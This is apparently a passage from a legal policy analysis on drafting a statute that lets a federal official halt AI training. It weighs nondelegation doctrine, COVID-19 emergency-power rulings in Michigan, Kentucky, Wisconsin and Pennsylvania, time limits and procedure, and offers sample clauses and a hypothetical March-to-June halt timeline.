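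Six of the seven justices agreed that the 1945 act covered the pandemic. Justice David Viviano thought an emergency that imperiled "public safety" did not include a threat to public health. He would have ruled against Whitmer on that narrower ground and left the act standing. When his colleagues rejected his reading, he cast the fourth vote to strike the act down. The court accepted Whitmer's broad reading of the act, but that reading exposed the act to the constitutional challenge. A lawyer defending a halt order runs the same risk if she argues that the statute covers almost anything.

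### Why "reasonable" and "necessary" were not enough

Justice Stephen Markman, writing for the majority, reasoned that the more subjects a power covers and the longer it lasts, the more precise its limits must be.

The 1945 act did badly on both scope and duration. It let the governor issue orders to protect life and property, which is a large part of what a state government does. Under the act, Whitmer told residents to stay home, closed schools, churches and bowling alleys, and banned the sale of carpet and paint. Her lawyer expected the emergency to last months more, until vaccines, treatments or immunity ended it, and the act would have let her continue for years.

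Markman found only two limits on this power, the words "reasonable" and "necessary." He thought "reasonable" added nothing, because judges never assume that a legislature has authorized unreasonable orders. He thought "necessary" ruled out too little. Every car trip puts someone's life at some risk, he pointed out, so a governor could call a ban on driving necessary.

He accepted that "necessary" can be part of an adequate standard. In 1991 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a law that let the Attorney General ban a drug temporarily when this was "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety". But that law also required the Attorney General to consider how people were abusing the drug, how widely, and what risk it posed to public health, and to give 30 days' notice.

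Chief Justice Bridget McCormack, in a dissent joined by Justices Richard Bernstein and Megan Cavanagh, found more limits on the power than Markman had. The law required a public emergency that imperiled public safety, and each order had to protect life and property or help control the emergency. Since nobody can predict what the next emergency will be, she did not see how the legislature could have been more specific. She also denied that the power was indefinite, because anyone affected could ask a judge to rule that the emergency was over or that a particular order was unnecessary.

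McCormack had the stronger argument about precedent. Both her court and the U.S. Supreme Court had upheld very vague standards and struck down delegations only where they found no standards at all. Markman took his strictest statement of the sliding scale from a 1986 ruling in which a federal trial court also noted that no court had ever struck down a delegation for lasting too long.

Her claim that the legislature could not have been more specific is weaker. The conditions for declaring an emergency limited when Whitmer could act, but gave her no guidance on which businesses to close. The act also gave judges little basis for deciding whether a ban on selling carpet was "necessary". The legislature could have listed the kinds of orders it intended for an epidemic, or the factors a governor must weigh, as Congress did for drugs.

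ICLE's *Navigate Your Practice Through COVID-19*, a guide for Michigan lawyers, records that on October 12 the court refused Whitmer's request to delay the ruling's effect until October 30. The court struck down the whole act, even though Michigan law requires judges to keep the valid parts of a statute where they can. The majority thought nothing workable would remain without the power to protect life and property.

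### Kentucky upholds its governor

Forty-one days after the Michigan ruling, Kentucky's highest court unanimously upheld Governor Andy Beshear's emergency powers in a similar dispute. *One Virus, Two Results*, a *Kentucky Law Journal* article, treats the two rulings as a case study in federalism.

Several businesses and the state's attorney general, Daniel Cameron, had challenged Beshear's orders. Cameron argued that the emergency statute, as Beshear used it, contained none of the policies and standards that Kentucky's constitution requires. Lower courts blocked some of the orders, but according to Justia's *Beshear v. Honorable Glenn E. Acree*, the state supreme court suspended those injunctions in July while it considered the case.

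In *Beshear v. Acree* (2020), decided on November 12, the Supreme Court of Kentucky approved nearly everything Beshear had done, according to the law firm Stoll Keenon Ogden (2020). Justice Lisabeth Hughes wrote that a highly contagious disease was "precisely the type of emergency that requires a statewide response" (Louisville Public Media, 2020). The court regarded emergency power as mainly executive under Kentucky's constitution, partly because the legislature sits for only part of the year. To the extent that the statute delegated legislative power, the court found its standards adequate.

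Beshear's opponents in the legislature then passed laws limiting his powers, and a lower court blocked them. In August 2021, the state supreme court ruled unanimously that the lower court should not have blocked the laws, as Louisville Public Media's *Ky. Supreme Court* (2021) reported. The same court thus allowed the legislature both to grant a broad power and to take much of it back.

Michigan's ruling gives drafters reason for caution, but the court decided it by one vote, and Kentucky's judges unanimously ruled the other way. A state that wants a halt statute has to start with its own constitution and its courts' past rulings on delegation. In a state like Michigan, an AI law that let the governor take any "reasonable" and "necessary" measure would be at serious risk of being struck down.

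### The federal test

Congress must give an official an "intelligible principle" to follow. The phrase comes from a 1928 ruling on a law that set tariff rates and let the President raise or lower them by up to 50% to even out production costs at home and abroad. The U.S. Supreme Court now asks whether Congress has made clear the general policy an official must pursue and the boundaries of the official's power. It expects more guidance for power over the whole economy than for power over a narrow technical matter.

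Only two federal statutes have failed this test, both in 1935. One let the President ban certain shipments of oil but did not establish whether, when or how he should do so. The other let him approve "codes of fair competition" for businesses throughout the country, with little guidance beyond the goal of economic recovery. The Court has since upheld laws that require agencies to set "just and reasonable" rates, to regulate in the "public interest", and to limit air pollution to the level "requisite to protect the public health".

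In 2019 the Supreme Court seemed close to changing the intelligible principle test. *Gundy v. United States* concerned a law that let the Attorney General decide how registration rules would apply to sex offenders convicted before it passed. The Court upheld the law, but The Regulatory Review's *Constitutional Continuity in a Time of Change* notes that only four Justices supported the test. Justice Gorsuch, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Thomas, dissented and called for a much stricter one. Justice Alito voted to uphold the law but was willing to reconsider the test in another case.

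The next major case was the U.S. Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Congress requires telecommunications companies to pay into a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service for rural areas, people on low incomes, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the amount, which for the first quarter of 2022 was 25.2% of the companies' projected revenue. Consumers' Research, a nonprofit, argued that this was a tax and that Congress had to set a rate or a cap itself.

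Six Justices disagreed, in an opinion by Justice Kagan. The statute requires the FCC to collect a "sufficient" amount, which she read as both a minimum and a maximum. She wrote that a friend asked to order sufficient food for five people would not be following instructions if they ordered 500 boxes of pizza. The statute also identifies who should benefit, and limits the subsidies to services that are essential, affordable and already in wide use.

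Kagan did not think a number was necessarily a better limit than words. A law that let the FCC collect up to $5 trillion would have a cap but would hardly restrain the agency. Gorsuch replied in dissent that even an absurd cap would have some value, because voters would know whom to blame for it. He also accused the majority of rescuing the statute by rewriting it. The FCC had long read several of the criteria as factors it only had to consider, but Kagan treated them as requirements.

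### What the Justices want now

The three Justices who dissented in 2025, Gorsuch, Thomas and Alito, want a stricter test. Under the one Gorsuch set out in *Gundy*, Congress must make the policy decisions that govern private conduct, but it may let officials fill in the details, find the facts on which a rule depends, or carry out tasks that already belong to the executive.

Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson want to keep the current test and apply it generously. Roberts, Kavanaugh and Barrett joined Kagan's opinion in 2025, so the current test has six votes, though not all are equally firm. Kavanaugh wrote separately that the test is "not toothless". He sees less need for a stricter one now that *Chevron* deference has ended and the major questions doctrine restrains agencies. He would give Congress more room to delegate in national security, and less when it delegates to an independent agency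 whose leaders the President cannot freely remove. A drafter can avoid the independent-agency problem by giving the halt power to a cabinet secretary.

Commentators disagree about what the 2025 ruling means for future cases. A *Harvard Law Review* comment, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), described it as part of "another bad year for nondelegation". Zaring (2026), in *Nondelegation in Winter (Again)*, expects the Court to police the separation of powers by other means. *Vindicating Nondelegation Doctrine*, published by the Cato Institute, argues that no precedent prevents the Court from striking down a statute on nondelegation grounds in future. A post on the legal blog Notice & Comment says lower courts may develop the idea, emphasized in all three main opinions, that larger powers require more guidance.

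In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), a case about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Roberts remarked in passing that the FTC has to give content to the "startlingly abstract" idea of unfair or deceptive practices. Gorsuch was more openly critical. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Justices Roberts and Gorsuch Cast Doubt on the FTC's UDAP Rulemaking Authority* (2026) suggests that all six conservative Justices may be ready to revive the nondelegation doctrine. That is a lot to infer from a remark the Court did not need to decide the case, especially when three of the six had voted to keep the old test a year earlier. Still, a halt statute may first be challenged many years after Congress passes it, so its drafters should try to satisfy Gorsuch if they can do so without making the law useless.

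### Four triggers for a halt

The 1935 oil case is the most useful warning for a halt statute. The law in that case clearly defined the subject of the President's power but gave him no criterion for using it. A clause that only lets a Secretary "suspend training of a covered model" has the same gap, however clearly it defines the model and the remedy, so it also needs to state the conditions that trigger a suspension.

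The four main choices fail in different ways. The figures in the table are only illustrations.

| Trigger | What it would miss | What it would wrongly catch | How fast it would age |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Computing threshold:** a training run uses more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations | A dangerous model that better methods have made cheap to train | A huge run for a harmless purpose, such as weather forecasting | Within a few years |
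| **Listed incident:** an AI system causes ten deaths or $500 million in damage | A danger that testers discover before anyone gets hurt | An accident unrelated to the model's abilities, such as a truck crash due to a broken sensor | Slowly, since kinds of harm change less than technology |
| **Capability finding:** tests show that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon | Abilities that the tests fail to reveal, or that nobody thought to list | A model that scores well on tests but would be little help in practice | Quickly for the tests, slowly for the list of dangers |
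| **Open standard:** the Secretary finds an "unreasonable risk" | Almost nothing, on paper | Any project that worries the current Secretary | Hardly at all |

A judge can check the developer's records to see whether a training run has crossed a computing threshold, so this trigger leaves little room for argument. If Congress itself banned all training above the threshold, it would have made the policy decision, which should satisfy even Gorsuch. But a clause saying that the Secretary *may* stop any run above the threshold leaves open when she should. A court might find the answer in the statute's other provisions, but it would be safer to state it in the clause.

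The number would also go out of date. Suppose better methods halved the computing needed for a given result every year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 3 × 10²⁴ after five years, far below the threshold. Congress could let the agency adjust the number within fixed bounds, as the law upheld in 1928 let the President adjust tariffs by up to 50%.

The listed-incident trigger should do well in court, because Congress sets the rule and the official only finds that a listed event has happened. The company's best argument would be that its system didn't cause the incident. For example, criminals who used a chatbot while planning a cyberattack might have managed just as well without it. The statute should therefore state how much the system must have contributed to the incident.

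The law should also specify whom the Secretary may halt after an incident. If one company's accident let her stop the whole industry indefinitely, the trigger would do little to limit her after the first accident. The larger drawback is that she can't act until somebody has been harmed. That may be tolerable for a cyberattack that closes a hospital for a day, but not for an epidemic.

**Capability finding.** The 1991 drug case is the closest precedent. The Attorney General could act before a drug had done widespread damage, but he had to consider specific evidence. A halt statute could require findings:

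> The Secretary may suspend training of a covered model only after finding that:
> (1) tests show the model could substantially help a person without expert training to cause mass casualties; and
> (2) no less restrictive order would prevent that harm.

The clause requires a "finding" because a Secretary told only to *consider* these points could then ignore them, which was Gorsuch's complaint about the FCC's criteria. "Substantially" is vague, but the Supreme Court has never required a statute to define exactly how much danger is too much. Gorsuch might still object that predicting what people could do with a model is closer to making policy than to finding a fact.

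The clause leaves the choice of tests to the agency. The 2025 ruling supports this, because the statute in that case called universal service an "evolving level" of service and let the FCC update it under fixed criteria. A halt statute could likewise define a fixed harm and let the agency update the tests for it.

Private firms may run many of the tests, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026), private parties may assist an agency only under its authority and supervision. Appeals courts disagree about how much supervision is enough. In cases about a private body that enforces safety and doping rules in horse racing, the Fifth Circuit held that the FTC's review of the body's penalties came too late, while the Sixth Circuit thought the FTC had enough control. Requests for Supreme Court review were pending in September 2026.

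A halt statute can avoid that dispute if a testing firm only reports its results and no order takes effect until the Secretary signs it. Letting a committee of AI companies halt a competitor would be much riskier. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers help set wages and hours for their smaller rivals.

An open standard such as "unreasonable risk" would probably survive in federal court today, since the Supreme Court has upheld "public interest" and "just and reasonable". But the Court found enough guidance in those phrases only by reading them with the rest of the statute, so a bare standard in a short AI bill would be weaker. Markman's majority would probably have found "unreasonable" as empty as "reasonable". Markman did allow, though, that a similar standard might be enough for a narrower power, and a halt statute would cover only one industry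 and a few kinds of order.

It would help if the halt statute defined unreasonable risk. Congress has limited the FTC's power over unfair practices to those that cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. A halt statute could similarly define unreasonable risk by the size of the possible harm, whether its victims could protect themselves, and what the public would lose from a halt. The Secretary would still have to use a great deal of judgment, but a judge could check whether she had addressed each point.

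### Combining a broad trigger with a narrow one

McCormack's point about unpredictable emergencies applies especially to AI. Each detail that makes a trigger easier to defend in court also leaves some danger uncovered. Such a gap could be serious, because a President who acts outside a limited halt law is in much the same position as Truman when he seized the steel mills.

A statute does not have to use the same trigger for every remedy. If judges expect more precise limits on greater powers, Congress can attach a broad trigger to a short, mild order and a narrow trigger to a long, severe one:

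> (a) If the Secretary has reasonable grounds to believe that a covered model poses a serious risk of mass casualties, the Secretary may order its developer to pause training, delay release and allow testing, for up to 14 days.
> (b) If the Secretary makes the findings required for a suspension, the Secretary may order the developer to suspend training for up to 180 days.

Under (a), the Secretary could respond to a danger that nobody had listed, and a mistake would delay the developer by two weeks. The delay would still be costly because expensive computers would sit idle, but the developer could save its work and resume. Under (b), she would need evidence, which she could collect during the pause under (a). That pause has to cover release as well as training, since the developer could otherwise publish the model before the tests were complete.

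The short order would cause most of the trouble. Fourteen days may be too little time to test a complicated model, and a Secretary who had not finished would be tempted to issue the same order again, as Whitmer did when she redeclared her emergency. The statute should specify whether the Secretary may do so and on what new evidence. A court might still review the order after it expired. The FCC's payment rate lasted only three months, but the Supreme Court ruled on it long after it had expired because the companies could expect to face similar charges again.

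The law can then use a computing threshold to determine which developers must report their training runs and submit to tests, but not which must stop. This makes the threshold's errors less serious, because the weather forecasters in the table would fill in some forms and continue their work. To cover small models that turn out to be dangerous, the Secretary would need a separate power to bring a model under the law based on a finding about its capabilities.

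The short order and the long one should each work without the other. Michigan's Supreme Court struck down the whole 1945 act because the majority saw nothing usable left without the broad power. If a court struck down the 14-day pause as too vague, the Secretary should still be able to order tests under another provision, make her findings and suspend the training run.

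## Setting procedure and time limits, and the Wisconsin rulings

Courts can strike down a halt order even when the statute clearly authorizes it, because an official skipped a required step or kept the order going too long. Wisconsin's COVID-19 orders failed for both reasons. In May 2020 the state's supreme court struck down a stay-at-home order, partly because the health department had not followed rulemaking procedure. In March 2021 it held that the governor could not keep declaring new emergencies over the same virus. Both votes were 4–3, and both rulings interpret Wisconsin statutes, so they do not bind judges elsewhere. But a halt statute could easily leave the same gaps, which a few more sentences would close.

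### The stay-at-home order

Governor Tony Evers declared a public health emergency on March 12, 2020. State law limited the emergency to 60 days unless the legislature extended it. On March 24 Andrea Palm, who ran the state health department without state senate confirmation, ordered residents to stay at home. She cited the governor's declaration and her department's own powers.

On April 16 she issued Emergency Order 28, which was to last until May 26, fifteen days beyond the governor's emergency. This time she relied only on her department's powers over communicable disease. Order 28 closed businesses that Palm did not consider essential and banned nonessential travel and gatherings of people from different households. It allowed golf courses to open but not miniature golf courses. Anyone who disobeyed risked 30 days in jail, a $250 fine or both. Four days later, Palm issued another order,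 with no end date, that set criteria for easing the restrictions.

The legislature went directly to the Wisconsin Supreme Court on April 21. The court decided *Wisconsin Legislature v. Secretary-Designee Andrea Palm* (2020) on May 13. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack, writing for the majority, held that Order 28 was a rule and that Palm had skipped the required procedure.

Wisconsin's definition of a rule includes a "general order of general application" that has the force of law. Palm argued that her Order 28 was not of general application because it dealt with one temporary situation. Roggensack thought the reason for an order was irrelevant and looked at whom it covered. Under a 1979 precedent about flood plain zoning, an order is of general application if it describes a class of people in general terms and new members can join. Order 28 applied to everyone in Wisconsin, and travelers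 joined the class when they entered the state.

The same definition exempts orders directed at specifically named persons, so an order for one named AI company to stop training would not be a rule. An order to "all developers of covered models" would be a rule even if only four companies qualified, because others could qualify later.

Wisconsin has a faster procedure for emergency rules. It skips the usual notice and hearing, but it still has at least eleven steps, and a legislative committee could suspend the finished rule. The legislature's lawyer thought the process could take 12 days, while the figures in the briefs were 18 to 49 days.

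The jail term weakened Palm's position. Her lawyer admitted that prosecutors would have to prove only that someone had violated the order, so Palm had in effect written a new crime by herself. Under Wisconsin precedent, breaking an agency's directive is a crime only if the agency properly issued it as a rule. Justice Rebecca Dallet wrote in dissent that the court could have removed the jail term and kept the rest of the order, as the state's lawyer had accepted. She was right that the penalty alone did not justify striking down the order. A halt statute can avoid this problem by defining the offense in its own text, for example as knowingly continuing a training run after receiving an order to stop.

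The majority also held that Order 28 exceeded Palm's authority even if she did not have to make a rule. The statute allows quarantine of people "infected or suspected of being infected", but she had confined everyone. It also allows "all emergency measures necessary to control communicable diseases". The majority refused to read those words broadly, because a 2011 law limits agencies to powers that a statute or a properly made rule grants explicitly. It left the closure of schools in force, and the statute names the power to close schools. This second holding mattered because the department could have fixed a purely procedural mistake by reissuing the same restrictions as a rule.

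On procedure, the dissenters had the better reading of the disease statute. The statute lets the department "promulgate and enforce rules or issue orders," and either may apply to the whole state. If every statewide order is a rule, the power to issue statewide orders adds nothing to the power to make rules. Justice Brian Hagedorn also pointed out that a "general order" elsewhere in Wisconsin law means one that applies statewide. He concluded that "general application" had to mean something else: that the order would also govern future situations.

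The majority's best answer was that the legislature had written 72 exemptions from the definition of a rule, including one about certifying trapping instructors, but none for disease orders. A drafter who wants an emergency order to be exempt from rulemaking should therefore write that exemption into the statute.

### The day after

The Wisconsin Legislature (2020), which won the case, had suggested in its brief that the court delay the effect of a ruling against Palm so that her department could write an emergency rule. The majority refused because more than two weeks had passed since the case began, and it trusted that the two sides had been working on a replacement. Roggensack, who wrote the majority opinion, said in a separate opinion that she would have delayed enforcement until May 20. Three dissenters also wanted a delay, so her vote would have been enough to grant one.

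No replacement was ready when the court struck down Wisconsin's stay-at-home order. Bars opened that night, and Michigan Public's *Wisconsin Bars Welcome Crowds After Court Strikes Down 'Safer At Home' Bans* (2020) describes a photo of at least 18 people crowded together in one bar 45 minutes after it reopened. Milwaukee and Dane County quickly issued their own restrictions. Evers warned of "massive confusion", according to an Associated Press report in KFF Health News' *After Court Invalidates Stay-At-Home Order, Wisconsin Descends Into Wild Wild West Chaos*.

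The health department published an outline of a new rule the next day and withdrew it the following Monday. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Evers administration withdraws coronavirus rule plan* reports that Evers said the plan clearly could not succeed because Republicans opposed a statewide approach and controlled the committee with the final say. Robin Vos, the Republican speaker of the state assembly, complained in WisPolitics' *Evers administration lays out framework for emergency rule* (2020) that the administration could have started work on the rule while the case was pending. His criticism was fair, although the committee might well have blocked an earlier rule too.

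An agency defending a halt order should have a replacement ready to sign, preferably one that is narrower or has been through more procedure. If a court struck down the original order, a company could restart a training run or publish a finished model about as quickly as bars reopened in Wisconsin after the ruling there.

### A new emergency or the same one?

Evers's first emergency expired on May 11, 2020. He declared a second on July 30 as infections rose, a third on September 22 after schools reopened, and several more after that. In February 2021 the legislature revoked the one then in effect, and he declared another the same day. A taxpayer, Jeré Fabick, had already challenged the declarations. On March 31, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled for him in *Jeré Fabick v. Tony Evers* (2021).

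Hagedorn, who had dissented in Palm's case, wrote the majority opinion. Under the emergency statute, a state of emergency "shall not exceed 60 days" unless the legislature extends it. He reasoned that this limit would have no effect if the governor could declare the emergency again every 60 days. The next section of the law lets a local emergency last as long as the emergency conditions do, so the legislature knew how to write an open-ended power. In 2002 it had also borrowed parts of a model law on health emergencies but left out a provision that would have let the governor renew a declaration every 30 days.

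Evers argued that each declaration was based on new facts. Confirmed cases had risen from 18,543 on June 1 to 51,049 on July 29, and the start of the school year then caused another surge. Hagedorn thought any governor could find something slightly different to report each month. In his view, the deciding factor was the "enabling condition", the danger that allowed the governor to declare an emergency. That condition was the same because the virus had been a constant danger for a year. He conceded that telling one condition from another "may not always be easy".

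Justice Ann Walsh Bradley's dissent showed how hard it can be to decide whether two events are part of the same emergency. She used an example from the governor's brief: heavy rain causes a flood, and two months later a weakened dam breaks. If both count as one emergency because they share a cause, the governor cannot declare another when the dam fails. She also worried that governors would delay their only declaration until things got worse. Fabick's lawyer had conceded that the governor could issue a separate order for a specific problem, such as a shortage of hospital equipment.

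The majority was right that the governor's reading gave the 60-day limit almost no effect. But the dam example is a serious objection to a test based only on causes, and the majority never said how it would decide such a case.

The time limit also had little effect while the case was pending. The court ruled eight months after the first unlawful declaration and more than four months after hearing argument. The emergency then in force had been set to expire on April 5, five days after the ruling (Moore 2021, *Fabick v. Evers*).

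### Limits from 21 to 90 days

Other states changed their limits in 2021. Pennsylvania's governor could previously declare an emergency for 90 days and renew it himself. The legislature voted in June 2020 to end the COVID-19 emergency, but the state's supreme court held that its resolution had no effect unless the governor had a chance to veto it. Legislators then proposed amending the state constitution, and voters approved the change in May 2021. An emergency now ends after 21 days unless the legislature extends it, and the governor cannot veto the legislature's decision. He also cannot declare a new emergency on "the same or substantially similar facts" without the legislature's approval.

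Kentucky's legislature limited emergency orders that restrict businesses, schools or gatherings to 30 days, and added a similar ban on redeclaring an emergency. The state's supreme court let these and other limits take effect in August 2021, in *Cameron v. Beshear*. The legislature was not in session, so Governor Beshear had to call it back in September. It extended the emergency to mid-January but ended the statewide mask requirement in schools. Ohio's legislature overrode its governor's veto to set a limit of 90 days, more than three times Michigan's 28.

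The right time limit depends on how soon a legislature can act. Twenty-one days is reasonable for Pennsylvania's legislature, which meets most of the year, but it would be risky where the legislature is out of session for months. Congress can move quickly when it agrees. It passed the CARES Act two weeks after the President declared a national emergency over COVID-19, but it also let the eviction moratorium lapse twice.

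### Why Congress cannot keep a veto

Adopting Pennsylvania's solution at the federal level would require amending the U.S. Constitution because of *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha, a student from Kenya, had overstayed his visa, and the Attorney General used a statutory power to let him stay. The same statute allowed either house of Congress to reverse such decisions, and the House of Representatives reversed this one. The Supreme Court held this legislative veto unconstitutional because it changed the legal rights of someone outside Congress, which Congress can do only by passing a bill through both houses and sending it to the President.

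Justice Byron White objected that Congress had put such vetoes into nearly 200 statutes because it needed some control over the powers it delegated. Losing them was a real drawback, but the rule has stood for more than forty years. The Wisconsin Supreme Court cited similar principles in 2025 when it struck down the legislative committee's power to block rules.

If a halt statute let the House cancel any halt order by majority vote, a court would strike down that clause and might leave the rest in force, as the Supreme Court did in *Chadha*. The Secretary could then halt AI training without the check Congress had relied on when it granted that power.

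Congress cannot end or extend a halt order by a vote of both houses unless the measure also goes to the President. A federal "joint resolution" goes to him and can become law, but a "concurrent resolution" does not go to him. In Wisconsin, however, a joint resolution does not go to the governor, so a drafter who copies a state's clause has to check what its terms mean.

Congress can still end an order by passing a law, but the President may veto it. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency President Trump had declared at the Mexican border. He vetoed the resolution, and the House failed to override the veto.

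A sunset avoids this. If the statute ends a halt order after 90 days, the order expires under a law that Congress and the President have already approved, so Congress doesn't have to vote again to end it. To continue the halt, Congress passes a new law in the ordinary way.

The disadvantage of a sunset is that a necessary halt can end because the Senate is deadlocked or the President refuses to sign. The statute can provide for a quick vote without a filibuster, but each house can change its own rules, and no statute can make members vote yes. Congress has to decide whether ending a halt too early would be worse than letting officials hold on to power under an order that lasts until Congress repeals it. For a power this intrusive, the sunset will be easier to defend in court, provided the first deadline leaves Congress enough time to pass a law.

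### Drafting the procedure

**Who signs.** The Wisconsin majority repeatedly stressed that Palm was unelected. A cabinet secretary is also unelected, but Senate confirmation and an express grant of power would weaken that complaint. The statute should also specify who signs when the post is vacant. The AI Kill Switch Act would give its power to the Secretary of Homeland Security. In November 2020 a federal judge in New York refused to recognize limits on a program for young immigrants because Chad Wolf, who had signed them as acting Secretary, did not lawfully hold that post.

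**Which steps to waive.** Federal agencies must usually publish a proposed rule and invite comments, but they may skip this for "good cause". An industry-wide halt order could lead to a long dispute over whether it was a rule and whether the agency had good cause. The statute can prevent that by waiving the requirement for the first order. It should still give affected companies a hearing soon afterwards. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a law that let federal officials stop a surface mine immediately if it endangered the public and hold a hearing later.

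The waiver should last only as long as the agency needs to complete the procedure it skipped. Roggensack observed that the governor's 60-day emergency had given Palm more than enough time to make a rule. An agency still skipping procedure in the third month will have trouble using the emergency as a justification, especially since judges tend to defer less as an emergency goes on.

Pennsylvania's phrase "substantially similar facts" leaves room for Evers's argument that changed facts justify a new emergency, since facts change every week. An AI halt law can instead define a new emergency by the model and the kind of harm. It also needs an exception that allows a new declaration when the harm that officials feared actually begins.

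A clause combining these choices might read:

> (a) The Secretary, or the Deputy Secretary if the office is vacant, may order one or more developers to suspend training of a covered model for up to 30 days. Rulemaking requirements do not apply to this order. A developer may demand a hearing within five days.
> (b) After disclosing the evidence and holding a hearing, the Secretary may extend the order once, for up to 60 days. The order then ends unless Congress extends it by law.
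> (c) The Secretary may not issue another order for the same kind of harm from the same model or a modified version of it, even if new evidence shows a greater risk. If that harm has begun, the Secretary may issue one further order for up to 14 days.

The clause assumes that the findings required for a suspension appear elsewhere in the statute.

### A halt from March to June

Suppose this clause is in force in 2027, and government testers find that a half-trained model can help a novice make a dangerous virus.

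| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| March 1 | The Secretary orders the developer to suspend training for 30 days. |
| March 3 | The developer sues and demands a hearing. |
| March 8 | The agency holds the hearing, and the Secretary keeps the order in place. |
| March 15 | The agency discloses its test results and proposes an extension. |
| March 26 | It holds a second hearing, at which the developer presents its own tests. |
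| March 30 | The first order expires at midnight. The Secretary has signed a 60-day extension that starts the next day. |
| May 10 | The Secretary asks Congress for another 90 days. |
| May 20 | The House passes the bill, but the Senate does not vote. |
| May 29 | The extension expires at midnight. |
| May 30 | The Secretary issues a new 30-day order, citing tests from that week in which the model gave better instructions for making the virus. |

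The developer would challenge the May 30 order as a renewal under another name. It should win, because the order concerns the same model and the same kind of harm, and under (c) stronger evidence doesn't make the danger new. Hagedorn's test would lead to the same result. Under Bradley's, the Secretary could argue that the latest tests were a new occurrence, much as Evers argued about the rise in cases.

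If the May tests had instead shown that the model could break into hospital computers, the new order would probably be valid, since that is a different kind of harm. The developer might argue that the agency had held this finding back until the first halt ran out. Congress could discourage that by requiring the agency to disclose every serious danger it knows of when it seeks the extension.

If somebody had used a stolen copy of the model to start an outbreak, the Secretary could extend the halt by 14 days. But stopping the training run would not recover the stolen copy, so she would need a separate power over systems already in use.

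Even if the developer is right about the May 30 order, it may lose the whole 30 days waiting for a judge. The Palm case was unusually fast, and it still took 22 days from filing to ruling. Congress could require the Secretary to get a court's approval before any second order against the same model takes effect, and allow a 72-hour pause while the judge decides. The judge would have to rule quickly on a technical question, but the only question would be whether the danger was new, and by May 30 both sides would have been arguing about the original danger for three months.

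## Defending an order as an emergency lengthens

In spring 2020 judges mostly deferred to health officials, accepting their judgment of the danger instead of making their own. The U.S. Supreme Court twice refused that year to lift limits on religious services, but in November it began to block them. The reason for this change matters to an agency defending a long AI halt. If judges lose patience as an emergency continues, any halt order becomes harder to defend the longer it lasts. An AI company has less reason to expect a similar change in its favor if the cause was a new Justice or the special protection of religion.

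### *Jacobson* and the first months

The main precedent for deference was the U.S. Supreme Court's *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905). Massachusetts let local health boards require vaccination when they thought it necessary for public health or safety, and the board in Cambridge did so while smallpox was spreading there. Henning Jacobson refused the vaccine and faced a $5 fine, about $140 in 2020 money. He offered to prove that vaccination often caused serious injury, and claimed that it had harmed both him and his son.

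Seven Justices ruled for the state. Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote that judges could strike down a health law only if it had "no real or substantial relation" to public health or was "beyond all question" a plain invasion of constitutional rights. He wrote that the legislature could choose between conflicting medical theories, but that judges could still stop arbitrary or oppressive measures, such as vaccinating an adult whose health made it cruel.

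*Jacobson* gives less support to emergency orders than Harlan's language suggests. The legislature had expressly authorized compulsory vaccination, most doctors had favored vaccination for nearly a century, and Jacobson could have paid the fine and stayed unvaccinated.

In 2020 some officials and judges treated Harlan's test as a looser rule for emergencies. According to the Center for American Progress' *Public Health Orders* (2020), the Fifth Circuit relied on *Jacobson* to rule 2–1 that Texas could restrict access to abortion during the pandemic. The governor later relented. The Texas case is a good reason to distrust such a loose test, because officials could use it against activities they already opposed.

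### Closing Pennsylvania's businesses

On March 19, 2020, Governor Tom Wolf of Pennsylvania closed the premises of every business he did not consider "life-sustaining" until further notice. Five days later, a real estate agent, a golf course and the campaign committee of Danny DeVito, a candidate for the state legislature, were among those who sued. When the Pennsylvania Supreme Court decided *Friends of Danny DeVito v. Wolf* (2020) on April 13, confirmed infections in the state had risen from 851 to more than 24,000.

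The court upheld the order, although three of the seven justices dissented in part. The emergency statute defined a natural disaster as a hurricane, flood, earthquake or similar event, "or other catastrophe" that causes serious harm. The challengers argued that a virus was not the same kind of thing, an argument that later defeated the eviction moratorium. The majority replied that the listed events shared only the harm they caused, and that the virus caused such harm too. The statute also let the governor control the "occupancy of premises" in a disaster area and even evacuate it, so the majority thought it clearly covered closing a golf course.

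The majority then asked whether the public interest required the closures, and whether they were reasonably necessary and not unduly oppressive. This test came from an 1894 case, not from *Jacobson*, but it was almost as easy to pass. When the challengers argued that open businesses also served the public, the majority answered that this was a policy choice for the governor and his health secretary.

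The majority excused the closures' weak procedure partly because the closures were temporary. Businesses got no hearing beforehand. Afterwards they could apply for a waiver, and about fifty employees reviewed more than 34,000 applications. Rejected applicants received a form letter and had no right of appeal. The majority admitted that the process lacked transparency but found no violation of due process, reasoning that full hearings would have overwhelmed officials fighting the disease. On May 6, the U.S. Supreme Court declined to suspend Wolf's order, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

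This was a reasonable ruling for the fourth week of a closure, but its reasoning would weaken as the closure continued. Wolf could renew the 90-day emergency himself, so a "temporary" closure could last a long time. An agency that halted an AI project could probably defend a form letter in the first month, but the letter would be harder to defend by the sixth, when the agency would have had ample time to write down its reasons.

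### The worship cases

On May 29, 2020, in *South Bay United Pentecostal Church v. Newsom*, five Justices of the U.S. Supreme Court refused to lift California's cap on worship services, which was 25% of a building's capacity or 100 people, whichever was lower. Of the five, only Chief Justice Roberts explained his vote. He noted that California had put similar or stricter limits on concerts, lectures and other events where crowds sit together for a long time. He also thought that officials dealing with scientific uncertainty needed especially broad latitude, particularly while still adjusting to "changing facts on the ground". Justice Kavanaugh, in dissent, compared churches to supermarkets, offices and hair salons, which had no such cap.

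Roberts wrote only for himself, and about an emergency request. Blackman (2021) reports in *The Essential Free Exercise Clause* that more than a hundred judges nevertheless relied on his opinion over the next six months, in constitutional and statutory challenges of every kind.

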